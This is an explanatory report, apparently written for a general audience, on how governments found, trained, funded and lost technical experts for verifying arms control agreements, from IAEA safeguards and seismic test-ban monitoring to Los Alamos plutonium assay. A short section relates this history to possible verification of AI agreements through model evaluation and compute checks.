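# Building and Keeping Government Technical Expertise for Verifying AI Agreements

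## What do the people who verify an agreement do?

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. States have done this since around 1960 for agreements on nuclear material, nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons. A small profession of physicists, seismologists, image analysts, inspectors, translators, lawyers and diplomats now does this work. Agreements to limit or test artificial intelligence (AI) would need a similar profession. The best evidence on how governments might build one is how they found, trained, kept and lost their earlier verifiers.

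### The basic terms

Monitoring means collecting evidence, and verification means judging what that evidence shows. Different people often do the two jobs. For example, a camera may monitor a store of spent nuclear fuel, while an official decides whether a gap in the recording points to theft or to a power cut. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, the former US arms control official Edward Ifft places that judgement at the political level, above the inspectors.

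Nobody in the field expects verification to be certain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has deemed a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A verifier therefore has to estimate how likely the available tools are to detect a given kind of cheating and how much the cheater would gain before anyone noticed.

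National technical means are a state's own remote tools for monitoring others, such as satellites and seismic stations. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water relied on them alone (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026), as did the first US–Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972. The treaties never defined the phrase, though they defined far smaller matters in detail, and Krass, in a 1985 study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, thought this omission was certain to cause friction. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over its interior. In the early 1980s the United States used its national technical means to detect one being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia.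 The Soviet Union called it a space-tracking station but later admitted that it violated the treaty.

An on-site inspection is a visit by inspectors to a declared or suspected site under agreed rules. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range weapons, the two sides exchanged data on their forces, and inspectors could visit a base at short notice to check it against the declared data. New START expired in February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues found that nothing had replaced it as of that April.

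Safeguards are checks, chiefly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that civil nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. An inspector might put a numbered seal on a container of spent fuel, and if the seal were broken at the next visit, it would show that someone had opened the container. The agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also made nearly 3,000 visits and other checks in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

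### From a sample to the Security Council

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA in 1992 and 1993 is a useful example of how these tasks combine, because the agency described the events in unusual detail. In 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May, it gave the agency a list of its nuclear material, and inspectors went to check it.

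At the Yongbyon nuclear centre, the **inspectors** found a huge, nearly finished building that their hosts called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US national laboratory PNNL, one inspector recalled that it was bigger than a standard plant of this type and that the team felt uneasy. They took many samples. Their unease came from knowing what a normal plant looks like rather than from any rule.

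The samples were worth taking because **instrument builders** had recently made them far more informative. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA gained access to environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe a surface and a laboratory measures the traces on the cloth. North Korea allowed the wiping voluntarily and, according to the inspector, did not yet know how much the technique could reveal.

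By July the **data analysts** had found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration of a single reprocessing run, in 1990, on fuel from one small reactor. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight, and the mixture depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Plutonium and liquid waste from a single run should therefore match each other, and both should match the reactor's history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the waste did not match the plutonium. The analysts could infer that undeclared plutonium probably existed, but they could not tell whether there were grams of it, consistent with a laboratory experiment, or kilograms, which would be a step towards a bomb.

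Other analysts studied satellite photographs from national intelligence agencies. They could compare a suspected waste site at Yongbyon with a known one in Iraq because the Soviet Union had supplied both. The photographs also showed that somebody had since covered the Korean site with earth and planted trees there. When IAEA officials visited a related building in September 1992, they saw only one storey, which was under military control. Later information suggested that the building had another level below ground.

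The dispute then moved into documents and meetings, where it depended on **linguists**. The IAEA's account does not mention translators, but the agency was asking for operating records, hearing a minister's explanations and exchanging telexes with Pyongyang, and somebody had to establish what each text conceded. On 30 March 1993, North Korea said it was ready to consult "on the implementation of the agreement", but the agency read the whole message and concluded that it granted no access. Treaties present the same problem because, as Ifft notes, an agreement in more than one language can always lead to more than one interpretation.

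North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency needed **lawyers** to answer. The safeguards agreement let the IAEA make a "special inspection" if the information it had was inadequate for its task, and the agency held that a military label did not exempt a site. The clause was standard, but inspectors remembered that nobody used it, because invoking it announced suspicion. Blix invoked it on 9 February 1993. A month later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The legal text mattered again because it kept the safeguards agreement in force for three months after such notice.

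**Negotiators** had meanwhile tried to make the clause unnecessary. Senior IAEA officials met North Korea's atomic energy minister in Vienna in late 1992, sent a team to the country in January and met the minister again in February. In March they offered to discuss arrangements to ease the military's security worries, provided inspectors could still take samples, but they still did not get access.

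The decision then fell to the IAEA's Board of Governors, whose members represent governments. The secretariat showed them the mismatched results and the satellite pictures, which according to the inspector was the first such presentation in the agency's history. The most important specialist at this stage is the **adviser to ministers** in each capital, who can explain whether a mismatch between isotopes might have an innocent cause and what would follow from a vote. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, because North Korea had refused access and the agency therefore could not rule out diversion. The Board did not find that North Korea had built a weapon or diverted plutonium.

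That restraint is normal. Ifft explains that inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" and leave it to others to call it a "violation", partly to keep visits civil and partly because a judgement may need evidence that inspectors on site cannot see. The dispute continued after the finding. In May 1994 Blix warned the UN that inspectors had been unable to sample reactor fuel properly, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported that some Security Council members wanted to threaten sanctions. Former US president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea that year, and the two sides negotiated a deal.

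Technical work binds politicians less than a technician might hope, judging by *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). Under US–Soviet treaties, each government judged the other's compliance, with no outside referee. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly violated one of these treaties, but it was unsuited to guiding interceptors and had little military value. The United States pressed the case hard anyway, partly because it had fair grounds to wonder about Soviet conduct elsewhere, and partly because the accusation helped it defend its own missile defence programme, which was incompatible with the same treaty. Good technical staff can still narrow the range of claims that a minister can defend in public.

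### Four kinds of employer

These people work for different organisations. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), a study the US Congress ordered, sorts the American ones by whether they mainly do research, operations or policy. International organisations are a fourth group.

| Employer | What its people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
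| Research laboratories and universities | Invent and test instruments, study what a violation would look like, train newcomers | The US national laboratories, which the government owns and contractors mostly run; university consortia |
| Operating agencies | Run sensors around the clock, carry out inspections, escort foreign inspectors | Air Force Technical Applications Center; Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
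| Policy departments | Negotiate, decide what needs monitoring, judge compliance | US State Department |
| International inspectorates | Inspect on behalf of all the parties to a treaty | IAEA; Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

Most of the money goes to research. The National Nuclear Security Administration is the part of the US Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories. In 2020 its research office had about $500 million a year for this field, while the State Department's arms control bureau had about $11 million for its own research.

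Each group depends partly on the others, so damage to one can affect the rest. The IAEA has neither the budget nor the staff for a large research programme and leaves most of that work to its member states, above all the United States. The Air Force centre that monitors the world for nuclear explosions also relies on the national laboratories for basic research. If a laboratory loses its radiochemists, the IAEA's inspectors in Vienna may not notice for years, until they find that no one has built the next instrument they need.

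Laboratories in turn need operators and policy officials to tell them what to build. The Air Force centre does this with a 20-year research plan. The State Department bureau publishes a list of verification needs every year, but it told the National Academies committee that the list had been largely ineffective, because nobody consistently pushed for it and each agency had its own priorities. A weak policy department also leaves a government with evidence but no one qualified to draw a conclusion from it. A US president who sends a treaty to the Senate must also send a formal State Department assessment of how well the country can verify it (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

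The loss of an inspectorate hurts small states most. A country such as Bolivia, to use Ifft's example, mostly relies on the international body to judge technical claims about Iran. Large states lose something as well, because inspectors can measure material inside buildings that satellites can only photograph from above. Iran is a recent example of such a loss, though war caused it, not a shortage of staff. The IAEA (2026) stopped all its fieldwork there in February 2026, and by June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant.

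The links between employers can fail even when every office is fully staffed. The National Academies committee found that coordination among the US agencies depended heavily on informal contact and personal relationships, which made it "fragile and transient". If so, one retirement could cut a laboratory off from the people who use its instruments.

### AI evaluation and compute verification

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Evaluators might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or try to talk it into giving dangerous help, and score the results. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and a centre in the US Commerce Department do this work. It could become part of verifying an agreement if states adopted rules about capabilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023)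 gives the example of a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattack reaches a set level on an agreed test. The score would then serve as evidence, as the waste samples did at Yongbyon, and people would still have to judge what it meant. They would face a difficulty that the radiochemists did not, because a model's score can change with the wording of the task and with the tools and time the tester allows.

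Compute verification means checking what AI chips exist, where they are and what they are used for. The idea rests on the fact that training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than lines of code. Under Baker's proposal, states would disclose their data centres, mechanisms on the chips would help show whether a training run had followed the rules, and inspectors would visit to confirm that the chips were present and had not been tampered with. Baker compares this with nuclear safeguards and judges the main foreseeable obstacles no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame, provided engineers first develop ways to check a chip's work without exposing its owner's data and software.

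States may not agree to checks that deep. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at about 59, while the ban on biological weapons, which are comparably dangerous, scored about 19. They attribute the difference mainly to politics, since two evenly matched rivals could each insist on seeing a great deal. The ranking is rough because the team chose the scoring weights during a two-day research event, but the gap between those two treaties is wide. For AI, they expect states to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by specified events more readily than access to training data or the systems themselves. If they are right, the first AI verifiers would spend more time reading company reports than inspecting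 data centres.

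## How did governments create a profession of test-ban monitors?

In 1958 few people had tried to tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. By the end of the 1960s the United States and Britain had specialists who could do it reliably, and American universities were training their successors. The US government built this expertise by paying for the growth of the whole field of seismology, but it started only after negotiators had gone to Geneva with almost no data.

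### The Conference of Experts

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political question, but then agreed. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air, and that underwater sound would reveal tests at sea. Explosions buried deeply enough to trap their debris were harder to monitor, because the only sign of them at a distance was seismic waves, vibrations that earthquakes also produce.

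The experts had very little data on those waves. Only a few tens of institutions in the world practised seismology, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). They mostly kept their records on paper, outsiders rarely saw them, and no single instrument could record both strong and weak signals. The conference had data from just one contained underground nuclear explosion, a US test called Rainier in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). That record was also disputed, because the US Atomic Energy Commission had first announced that instruments detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away. When scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km (about 2,300 miles), based on a recording from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had traced many wiggles of about the same size within 24 hours,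 so an analyst who did not already know when Rainier went off could hardly have picked it out.

The experts accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes, which they called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground should first move down at at least some stations. To apply the test, a monitor needs recordings from several stations around the event, each clear enough to show which way the ground first moved.

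The number of stations needed depended on the size of the smallest explosion the network had to identify. Two young physicists, Harold Brown of the Livermore weapons laboratory and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, did the calculation for the US delegation. They wanted to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more and required a clear first motion at five stations, so they estimated that the network would need about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of atmospheric tests, and thought the existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground ones. Western experts replied that the country under suspicion would control many of those stations, and that anyone could reverse the recorded first motion by switching a few wires.

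William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. This network would identify 90% of events at five kilotons but only a small share at one kiloton. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining 10%, which the Soviet side put at 20 events a year and the American side at 100.

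Much of the difference between 650 stations and 170 came from the choice between a detection threshold of one kiloton and one of five, which is a judgement about how much cheating a government can tolerate. Richards and Zavales think the scientists were answering political questions on which they had no special standing. The State Department had sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

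### The dispute over new data

In October 1958 the United States set off several more explosions under the Nevada desert. Only two of them, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave seismic records good enough to assess the proposed network. From these, American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. If explosions gave weaker signals than assumed, many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of any given size. In January 1959 the chief US negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that Penney's network would reach its 90% mark at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions, compared with the 20 to 100 the conference had expected.

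This correction was also badly wrong. Romney estimated that 100 to 500 of those confusing earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the accepted number was roughly zero. Romney had assumed too many earthquakes (about 20,000 a year of magnitude 4 or more, against a modern count of about 7,500) and had underestimated the network's sensitivity. Policymakers therefore got one estimate that looked too hopeful and, within months, another that was far too gloomy, both from competent people.

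Soviet and Western scientists met again at the end of 1959 to argue about the Nevada data. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth read the transcripts, and Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows how much hung on a choice between two lines through a handful of points. Seismic magnitude $M$ is a logarithmic measure of the strength of a signal. For an explosion with a yield of $Y$ kilotons, the Americans fitted

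$$M = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y$$

and the Soviets fitted

$$M = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y.$$

At one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the predicted magnitudes are 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, so this difference of about half a magnitude greatly changed the monitors' workload. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists' final report put the number at 3,000.

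The two sides disagreed partly about which readings to count. The Soviet side excluded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, and the Americans included them. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. The physicist Hans Bethe, a supporter, joined an opponent in presenting a theory that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300. Barth found no evidence in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. There were so few data that a sincere expert could defend either position.

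### Vela Uniform

Eisenhower's science adviser had meanwhile asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner how to improve seismic monitoring. Its March 1959 report suggested technical fixes, such as raising the number of seismometers at each post from 10 to 100, but its most important recommendation in the long run was to fund basic seismology. The panel wanted modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations around the world and a research budget of about $18 million a year. Until then, basic seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year in national support.

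The Defense Department started the programme, Vela Uniform, in September 1959 and ran it through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded speculative research. Accounts of the programme's size differ because they count different things. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, puts spending at $66 million a year, including prototype stations and experimental explosions as well as research, and calls the programme the country's largest terrestrial science effort at the time. Barth calculates that government funding for seismological research grew more than 30-fold in the early 1960s.

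Much of the money bought equipment. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which had about 120 stations with identical instruments, most of them outside the United States. The identical instruments let seismologists compare records from different continents without first arguing about the machines, as the delegations had done for weeks in 1959. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* describes how the designers also tuned the instruments to pick up weak surface waves, which proved to be a very good choice.

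The money also paid to train seismologists. *Charles Archambeau* (Barth, 1998), notes on an interview with a seismologist who entered graduate school at Caltech in 1959, describes how this worked. Archambeau came from a poor mining family, and neither he nor most of his classmates could have afforded Caltech on their own. Defence contracts supported them as research associates, and they worked on problems that interested the Pentagon and the CIA. The requests for proposals were so broad, covering the structure of the Earth, the physics of earthquakes and signal processing, that a student could do basic science and still be useful to the sponsor. Archambeau went on to work for the company that ran Vela's data centre in Virginia, which had lent him money for his studies in return for a promise to join it. Caltech later hired him back with tenure, and he and his contemporaries trained the next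 generation.

Archambeau thought Vela had wasted a lot of money, especially on one very large array of seismometers, and that the Air Force's monitoring centre was slow to use good results. He also remembered colleagues who kept quiet on political questions for fear of losing their contracts. This is one man's memory, and he had quarrelled with the centre, but such problems are plausible in a field with a single rich customer.

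Outside accounts support him on the growth in numbers. Robert Wallace, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, remembered that before Vela there were few competent seismologists and that some people called the subject "a cottage industry" (Wallace, in *Earthquakes, Minerals and Me*). A committee of seismologists reported in the National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) that university and industrial seismological research had grown tenfold in Vela's first five years.

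The scientific breakthrough came from looking at more of the record than the first motion, which had proved unreliable because background noise often hides which way a trace begins to move. In the early 1960s, several seismologists noticed that explosions produce weak surface waves, which spread along the ground. One group compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions whose other waves were of similar size. Most of the earthquakes had produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. The new network let analysts apply this test routinely to events of magnitude 4.5 and above anywhere in the world. The test, combined with an event's depth and location, was enough to police the kind of limit the two sides had discussed in 1960.

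The seismic research came too late for the negotiators. In July 1963 the US delegation in Moscow made a last attempt at a full ban and tried to arrange talks between its one seismologist, Frank Press, and his Soviet counterparts. The Soviets said all of them were away or unavailable. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s American monitoring had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody ever built the Geneva network. It is impossible to know whether better seismology would have produced a full ban in 1963, since the Soviet Union was also refusing more than two or three inspections a year and many in Congress opposed any such treaty. But the United States began funding the research only once negotiations were under way, and the work took most of a decade.

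### Blacknest

Britain relied on a small permanent group. From 1961 it was based at Blacknest in Berkshire, where it worked on what the British call forensic seismology and advised the government on seismology. The group built an array of seismometers in Scotland during the 1960s and worked with the host countries on others in Canada, Australia, India and Brazil (Peacock and Bartholomew, 2024, *Seismic Data Archive in the United Kingdom to support Nuclear Test Monitoring*). The Canadian and Australian arrays are now part of the international test-ban network.

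Blacknest was an outstation of the British government's nuclear weapons establishment. In 1985, a defence minister told the House of Lords that British work on monitoring a full test ban was centred mainly there (Hansard (1985)). The group describes its main function as developing and maintaining expertise (AWE Blacknest). Its seismologists were still presenting work at a scientific conference in 2024, more than 60 years after the group began. Over the same period, responsibility for the American research passed between agencies several times.

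### The funding after 1970

American funding rose very quickly, fell, recovered and fell again. In the table below, the figures for 1957 and 1961 come from the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*, and the rest come from the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). None are adjusted for inflation.

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
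|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Federal support for seismology | About $0.5 million |
| 1961 | Federal support for seismology | Almost $30 million |
| Before 1970 | Total spending on seismology for test monitoring | $202 million |
| 1970 | ARPA seismic research | $31 million |
| 1975 | ARPA seismic research | $9 million |
| 1979 | ARPA seismic research | $8 million |
| 1982 | ARPA seismic research | $18 million |
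| 1987 | ARPA seismic research | $16 million |
| 1995 and 1996 | Basic and applied research by outside groups, several agencies | About $12 million a year |
| 1997 | Defense Department money for such research | $8.8 million |

The collapse in spending in the 1970s probably hurt the scientists less than it appears to have. Much of the early money went on building and running arrays, which cost less once they were built. Universities got around $6 million a year from ARPA until 1983, but US prices more than doubled during the 1970s, so the same budget came to buy much less research.

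From 1983, ARPA spent a growing share of its money on regional arrays and a computer centre, and university work shrank. In 1990 Congress took funds from ARPA to create a separate university programme under the Air Force. That programme issued 57 grants and contracts, but it had budget trouble every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

In April 1994 the Defense Department handed applied seismological research to the Energy Department. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*, by the State Department seismologist Jih (2024), describes the understanding behind the transfer, which was that the Energy Department would build a programme at its national laboratories and keep supporting universities and companies through open competitions. It gave these outside groups about $3.7 million in 1995 and $4.4 million in 1996,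 but planned to give them only about $0.4 million in 1997. Its test-ban research budget for 1997 was $69.6 million, including $45.1 million for satellites and $11.6 million for seismic methods, so the subject as a whole was not short of money, but very little of it was meant for people outside the laboratories.

ARPA left the field in a 1996 reorganisation, and the Defense Department merged what remained into one office. That left $8.8 million for outside research, down 27% from $12 million. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had opened for signature in September 1996, expanded the work. It banned nuclear explosions of any size, so researchers had to study much smaller and messier signals. Its monitoring network would also detect sound in the oceans and the air and sample radioactive particles and gases.

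The National Research Council panel that examined these cuts worried about their unpredictability as much as their size. It argued that researchers choose their problems years ahead. A professor who takes on doctoral students in test monitoring needs to know that the grant will last until they finish, and a company has to decide whether to keep a specialist team together. If funding swings from year to year, sensible people won't commit to the field, and the best of them, who have the most alternatives, "will turn away from CTBT monitoring and take up other fields" (National Research Council). Bright newcomers will stay out too. Because research grants also train the people who go on to staff the monitoring centres, the government would run short of operators some years later.

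The argument is plausible, and the seismologists who avoided the Air Force programme are decent evidence for it, though the panel did not say how many people left the field. The panel asked for a research budget committed several years ahead. It also wanted basic research protected from urgent engineering projects, which had tended to displace it at ARPA. It praised the Air Force monitoring centre for hiring several well-trained seismologists while under orders to cut staff, because they had brought new methods into daily use faster. Other kinds of verifier also suffered losses after 1991, but for different reasons.

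### How much depended on earthquakes

A seismologist who lost a monitoring contract could use much the same skills to study earthquakes. The Geological Survey's Vela team in Denver was assigned to map the structure of the Earth's crust so that analysts could interpret waves from Soviet tests. As Vela projects wound down in the early 1960s, the team looked for other work, and after the great Alaskan earthquake of 1964 it moved to California to study natural earthquakes. Wallace says the team took the initiative itself.

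Civilian money followed, partly by luck. Wallace recalls that the Survey's earthquake budget rose from about $1 million a year to about $7 million under President Nixon, apparently because a congressional staffer liked the idea of setting off earthquakes on purpose to release strain safely. A damaging earthquake in southern California in 1971 added to the pressure, and in 1977 Congress authorised $55 million for a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards, compared with ARPA's seismic research budget of $11 million that year.

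The profession began with defence money, however, which trained the first large cohort. Earthquake research had supported only a tiny field before Vela, and the big civilian programme arrived nearly two decades after the Geneva conference. Civilian careers could then keep people in practice when defence budgets fell.

The history of infrasound monitoring suggests how a government can lose expertise. The United States used infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, to monitor atmospheric nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s. The work dwindled after the 1963 treaty, when most testing moved underground. When the 1996 treaty called for a worldwide infrasound network, the country had "only a few experts in infrasound" and almost no facilities for research on it (National Research Council). The council's panel asked the government to publish what it had learned decades earlier.

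This comparison makes the civilian explanation look stronger than it is, because infrasound also lost its military purpose at the same time, while seismology kept its own. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early negotiations failed, or about one a week, and the US government wanted to know about the foreign ones whether or not a treaty banned them. A second use need not be civilian either. The study of underwater sound was strong in 1997 largely because the navy wanted to find submarines. Blacknest has lasted with monitoring as its main job, although it could presumably recruit from university departments that taught seismology for other reasons. This evidence suggests that a second employer helps a great deal, but that a government willing to fund a small group for decades may be able to manage without one.

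A civilian career also makes it easier for monitors to leave. The unstable budgets of the 1990s would have driven away fewer seismologists if they had had no other work to go to. Their skills then remain in the country, but the government must still be able to call on them. In 1997 the panel found little coordination between the agencies that monitored explosions and the Geological Survey, which monitored earthquakes. It thought this unfortunate because most of the signals that analysts would find difficult would come from earthquakes.

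### Monitoring since the 1996 treaty

The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is nearly complete. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of Nuclear Monitoring* (2025), 307 of the 321 planned facilities were sending data to Vienna in September 2025. The network has located all six North Korean nuclear tests, and the area of uncertainty around its location estimates shrank from 800 square kilometres to about 100 over the series. In October 2024 it detected two small events in northern Iran, which analysts confirmed were natural.

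The test-ban organisation has also found civilian users for its data. Warning centres in 21 countries use the data to judge whether an earthquake is likely to cause a tsunami, and scientists have used them to track whales and measure changes in ocean temperature. These uses give more governments a reason to keep paying for stations even though the treaty is not yet in force.

US research funding remains uncertain. The State Department has long run a small programme that quickly puts new methods into use. Jih dates the peak of the programme's seismic work to 2018–2021, and by May 2024 the department was looking for a sustainable way to continue despite tight budgets.

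The international network now has a rolling 20-year plan for replacing its equipment, which spreads the cost over time. Replacing its staff is harder to plan. Sergio Barrientos, who directs Chile's National Seismological Center, told the organisation's 2025 conference that key personnel, and the knowledge they have gained from working so long in one place, keep him awake at night.

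## Why did weapons laboratories hold so much of the expertise?

University seismologists learned to recognise nuclear tests from a distance, but much of the other technical work of verification, especially measuring nuclear material, developed in the laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons. These laboratories had the plutonium, the security clearances and the instrument builders, and their weapons budgets paid for the buildings and the guards. Nearly every new IAEA inspector since 1980 has trained at one of these laboratories, Los Alamos. But the laboratories also had a strong interest in continuing to test weapons, and the US government relied on their scientists for advice on whether it could verify a test ban.

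### Public property, private staff

The US government owns Los Alamos, but a contractor, currently Triad National Security, employs the staff and runs the site day to day. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia under the same arrangement, with a workforce of 16,320 (Sandia National Laboratories, 2026). Both laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, a legal category for long-term work that neither a government department nor an ordinary contractor could do as well.

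Federally funded research centres run by contractors date from the Second World War, when many people thought that federal rules made it hard to recruit and keep scientists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021), many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to these centres, because a contractor employs the staff. Contracts run for up to five years, and the government can renew them repeatedly. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had been working under the same contract since 1964. The regulations encourage long relationships because stability helps a centre attract good people. The centres also get access to sensitive government data that an ordinary contractor would not see.

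Security clearances matter a great deal in this field. To estimate the size of a foreign nuclear test, for example, an analyst needs a formula based on tests of known size, and the values in the United States' formula are secret. Weapons scientists were already cleared to see such secrets, and many had worked on the tests that produced them.

The Department of Energy's *DOE Laboratory Tables* show about $5.1 billion for Los Alamos in 2026, of which $4.3 billion, or 85%, was for weapons activities. Work against the spread of nuclear weapons, which covers most verification research, got $377 million, including $109 million for detecting nuclear explosions. The weapons budget included $580 million to operate the facilities and $156 million for physical security. A verification programme that had to run and guard its own plutonium site would need far more money than it now gets.

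Verifiers at weapons laboratories work for an employer with other priorities. In the 2027 budget, the president requested 39% more for weapons at Los Alamos and 8% less for nonproliferation.

### Keepin's programme

Robert Keepin, a nuclear physicist at Los Alamos, spent two years at the IAEA in Vienna in the mid-1960s and ran its physics section. Inspectors then had no quick way to check whether a plant's records were accurate or its containers correctly labelled. They could send samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis, but this destroyed the sample, took a long time and often disrupted the plant (Bartman, 2022, *Waging nuclear peace*). If the operator disputed the result, nobody could measure that sample again.

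Keepin thought that inspectors could measure the material's radiation instead, and that Los Alamos should build the instruments. Howard Menlove, who joined him in 1967, remembers his pitch that the laboratory already had the staff, the nuclear material and the technology to keep track of it. The director, Norris Bradbury, agreed. Keepin then had to persuade the Atomic Energy Commission and a committee of Congress to pay for the work, which took what Smith's *The Nuclear Safeguards Program* calls "briefings, hearings, buttonholing, and budget reviews".

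The programme began on 1 December 1966 with about 15 scientists. Menlove recalls that they expected to exhaust the subject within five years. By 2022 about 300 people, still including Menlove, worked in the groups that had grown out of the programme.

Los Alamos was also the programme's first customer, because it had to account for its own plutonium. In 1967 the laboratory set up a committee to bring the safeguards researchers together with its plutonium chemists and metallurgists, who had awkward measurement problems every day. Smith credits this contact with giving Los Alamos an early lead that it never lost. The instruments then spread to industry. From 1970 the team sent a mobile laboratory around American nuclear plants, and in 1971 it installed a machine for checking fuel rods at a General Electric factory in North Carolina. There was therefore demand for the skill outside arms control,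 as there was for seismology in the study of earthquakes.

Smith wrote in 1983 that most of the programme's $12 million a year came from the Energy Department's safeguards office, so weapons money did not directly pay all the specialists' salaries. The weapons programme did provide the site, the material and a large employer, which probably made a long career in a small field less risky.

### Measuring plutonium without opening the can

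Non-destructive assay means measuring nuclear material without taking a sample, usually by detecting its radiation. The simplest version uses gamma rays. Each radioactive isotope emits them at particular energies, so a detector that sorts them by energy can show which isotopes are present and in what proportions. The method works less well on large or shielded objects, because dense material absorbs gamma rays and the detector may register only those from the surface.

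Neutrons penetrate much better. Some plutonium isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, split spontaneously at a high rate, and each split can release several neutrons at once. A counter helps separate these events from stray neutrons by detecting neutrons that arrive almost together.

An inspector can combine the two measurements to find how much plutonium a sealed can holds. Suppose the neutron count corresponds to 36 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6% of the plutonium. The total is then

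$$\frac{36\ \text{g}}{0.06} = 600\ \text{g}.$$

The real calculation also corrects for other isotopes and for neutrons that cause further splitting inside the can. Uranium-235, the isotope that matters most in uranium weapons, rarely splits on its own, so in a method called active assay, the inspector fires neutrons at the sample and counts the neutrons that come out. Another method, calorimetry, measures the heat that plutonium gives off.

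In a demonstration for NPR's *How Do You Find Plutonium?* (2015), an instructor could measure the 606 grams of plutonium in a can to within a gram. As early as 1971, Los Alamos presented the IAEA with a battery-powered gamma-ray detector the size of a briefcase, which inspectors used for many years.

### What inspectors practise

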